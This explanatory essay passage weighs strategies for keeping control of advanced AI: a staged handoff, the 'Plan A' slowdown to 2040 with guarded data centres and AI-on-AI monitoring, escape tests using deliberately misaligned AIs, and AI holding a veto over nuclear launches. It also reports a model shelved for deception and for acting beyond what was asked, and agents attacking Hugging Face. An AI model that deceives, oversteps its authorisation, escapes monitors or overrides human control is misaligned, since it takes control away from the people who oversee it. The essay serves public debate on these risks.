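The hard decision is when to stop the research and move on to the successor. Each extra year of research makes the successor more trustworthy but adds another chance of losing control before the work is done. In this illustration, people lose everything if that happens.

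| Years of research before moving on | Chance that the successor deserves trust | Overall chance of success if control fails 3% of the time each year | Overall chance if it fails 10% of the time each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 86% | 76% | 56% |
| 5 | 87% | 75% | 51% |

If control has a 3% chance of failing each year, people should wait four years before trusting the AI, and if the chance is 10%, only two. Weaker control therefore forces them to trust the AI sooner, when they understand it less well. The main difficulty is that they would have to estimate the second column themselves, partly from research the AI had done for them.

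### Plan A: a slowdown until 2040

The most detailed staged plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plan A describes, year by year, what they think governments should do instead. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

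In the story, the United States and China realise in the late 2020s that neither can slow down alone. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Because the two countries don't trust each other, it has to work even if both are trying to cheat:

- They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
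- They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

Existing companies keep training AI in these data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. For the rest of the decade, a vast number of these AIs work on alignment and most of humanity's other problems.

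During the pause, safety depends mainly on controlling the AIs. The data centres' connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs to test whether they can escape through hacking or manipulation. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, so nobody in the story builds one yet.

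The authors don't want to go much slower, because they expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 54% chance of lasting 12 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

Hidden chips set another limit. If progress depended only on the number of chips, the missing 1.5% of a country's chips would take about 11 years to do work that all of its chips could do in two months. The AI Futures Project likewise calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

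### Who decides after 2040

In Alexander's story, people hand over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Presidents and parliaments still make everyday policy, but AI has the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a leader attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, the AI refuses. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander thinks people should let them take until 2100 if they ask. The superintelligences then help plan humanity's future in consultation with human governments.

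This hands over only a few decisions, but the others depend on them. It is also the clearest case where an AI's firm values conflict with human control. To refuse a coup, the AI has to decide what counts as one. Suppose a court rules that a president's term has ended, the legislature says it hasn't, and both sides give orders to the missile force. The AI would in effect choose the government. An AI that can refuse a usurper can also refuse an elected government that wants its missiles back, so people would need to agree beforehand on who could overrule it and how.

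People could also lose much of their influence before 2040. The economy in the story roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone else lives on a government dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. They would be very rich but would have lost the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues say comes from being needed. The plan protects control of the system for a decade, but whether people control outcomes depends on two governments continuing to share the money.

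### Objections to Plan A

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who thinks limiting chips is not enough. Researchers might discover a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence, and Plan A would require the companies to make their ideas public. A method ten times as efficient would cut the 11 years estimated for hidden chips to about 13 months. The commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research outside a group with security clearance.

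One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant said that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it secretly, which would make the deal unstable. Others noted that Plan A does include attempts to slow research on methods. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on whether such a method exists and how soon someone would find it.

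Another commenter would rely on keeping chips scarce and let research on methods continue more freely, which might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, whereas Plan A allows a lot of new computing power. The scenario also describes four alternatives to Plan A, which SmarterX lists: a coalition against China (Plan B), using America's lead to allow for strict safety rules (Plan C), a lightly regulated race (Plan D), and a global moratorium (Plan S). The author who replied said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

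One supporter of a longer delay would use the time to make people more intelligent, which would narrow the gap between human overseers and AI. The author answered that greatly raising everyone's intelligence within 30 years would be almost impossible.

Alexander's claim that none of this really matters if AI progresses slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, seems too relaxed. Joint control of the world's chips would still give two governments enormous power over an ordinary technology, and they might not give it up once the danger had proved to be small.

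Plan A's greatest weakness is its political assumption that American leaders make only good choices while other governments behave as they normally would. The plan is therefore more useful as a standard for judging other proposals than as a guide to what governments will do.

### What each strategy needs from control

| Strategy | What it assumes about control | How long control has to last | What happens if control fails |
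|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | People can enforce the limits on any system | Indefinitely | Defences across society have to contain the harm |
| A ban | Nobody can control a superintelligence, but governments can stop people building one | Until scientists agree that it is safe | A secret project builds one, probably with little preparation |
| Deterrence | Rivals can detect and stop a dangerous project | As long as the threat is believable | Sabotage comes too late, or starts a war |
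| A staged plan | People can hold AI of about human level | Until a successor deserves trust | An untrustworthy AI shapes its successors |
| Plan A | Guards and monitors can hold AI at the level of top human experts | Until about 2040 | People try to trade with the escaped AIs |
| An early handoff | Control will end anyway, or ought to | Until AI meets the conditions | People depend on whatever values the AI has |

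Narayanan and Kapoor's limits have to last longest, but against systems that people have deliberately kept weak. The staged plans need control for only a few years, but AI could be changing fastest in those years. A ban and deterrence avoid the problem of controlling a superintelligence by controlling companies and governments instead, which people have some experience doing.

### What companies have done

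AI companies gave up some speed in 2026, though less than their leaders said was necessary. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

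Overseers depend on both kinds of behaviour, so this was a sensible reason to stop. The decision shows that a safety test can stop a major release at a leading company. But the wait was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Two weeks before OpenAI's decision, Amodei (2026) had called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet.

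Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

His two main rivals agreed the same day, though their statements didn't commit any company to anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right': Musk and Altman back Anthropic CEO*).

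Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported in July that no company can risk slowing down alone. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like that does little to reassure a company that its rivals will slow down too.

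On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own. For 14 days after training a new leading model, it will not use that model to improve later ones. This wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends. Even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

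Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car. He supposes that once AI was improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would add 12 weeks, which is less than the 14 weeks the city's engineers need to fix a single fault.

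The longer waits would make a real difference. A waiting period sets a minimum gap between a model and any successor it helps to build, however fast AI research becomes. With a 90-day wait, the engineers could almost keep up even if building each model took no time.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should set their own speed, especially one that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wants a law, so the objection is stronger against relying on his company's promises than against his proposals. OpenAI has since called for shared capability thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate, but it did not specify the first threshold. It also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build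 more capable AI* (2026).

### Measures worth taking under every view

Planners can justify some precautions without knowing the chance of keeping control. In the fallback formula, a measure with no downside when control holds has a threshold of 100%, so it is worth taking at any probability. Every real measure has some downside, but a few come close to having none because they are useful whether control holds or fails.

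Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, for example, would help people who disagree about whether control will last. People who expect it to last want evaluators to find faults while engineers can still fix them. Supporters of a ban want the evidence evaluators gather, and supporters of handing power to AI need someone to test whether an AI deserves it. The evaluators would have to be free to publish bad news.

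OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documents to justify any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) before they continue it. Ideally these documents would be as rigorous as the safety arguments in aviation, though OpenAI admits that AI is harder to analyse. A supporter of a ban might worry that they would make dangerous work look respectable, but that would depend on whether anyone outside the company could reject them.

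Keeping people able to do essential work also helps under every view. A trained crew that can run the city's grid by hand makes the off switch usable, slows the growth of dependence and gives people a way to take power back after a handoff. The crew costs money every year, and a council under pressure to save will be tempted to cut it.

Tools for checking how other countries use their chips are probably the most urgent. A ban, Plan A and an international speed limit would all need them, and they would make deterrence less likely to start a war by mistake. One risk is that inspectors could steal secrets. But Alexander estimates that the tools will take a year or two to develop, so governments that wait until they agree on a plan will have no way to check on one another when it begins.
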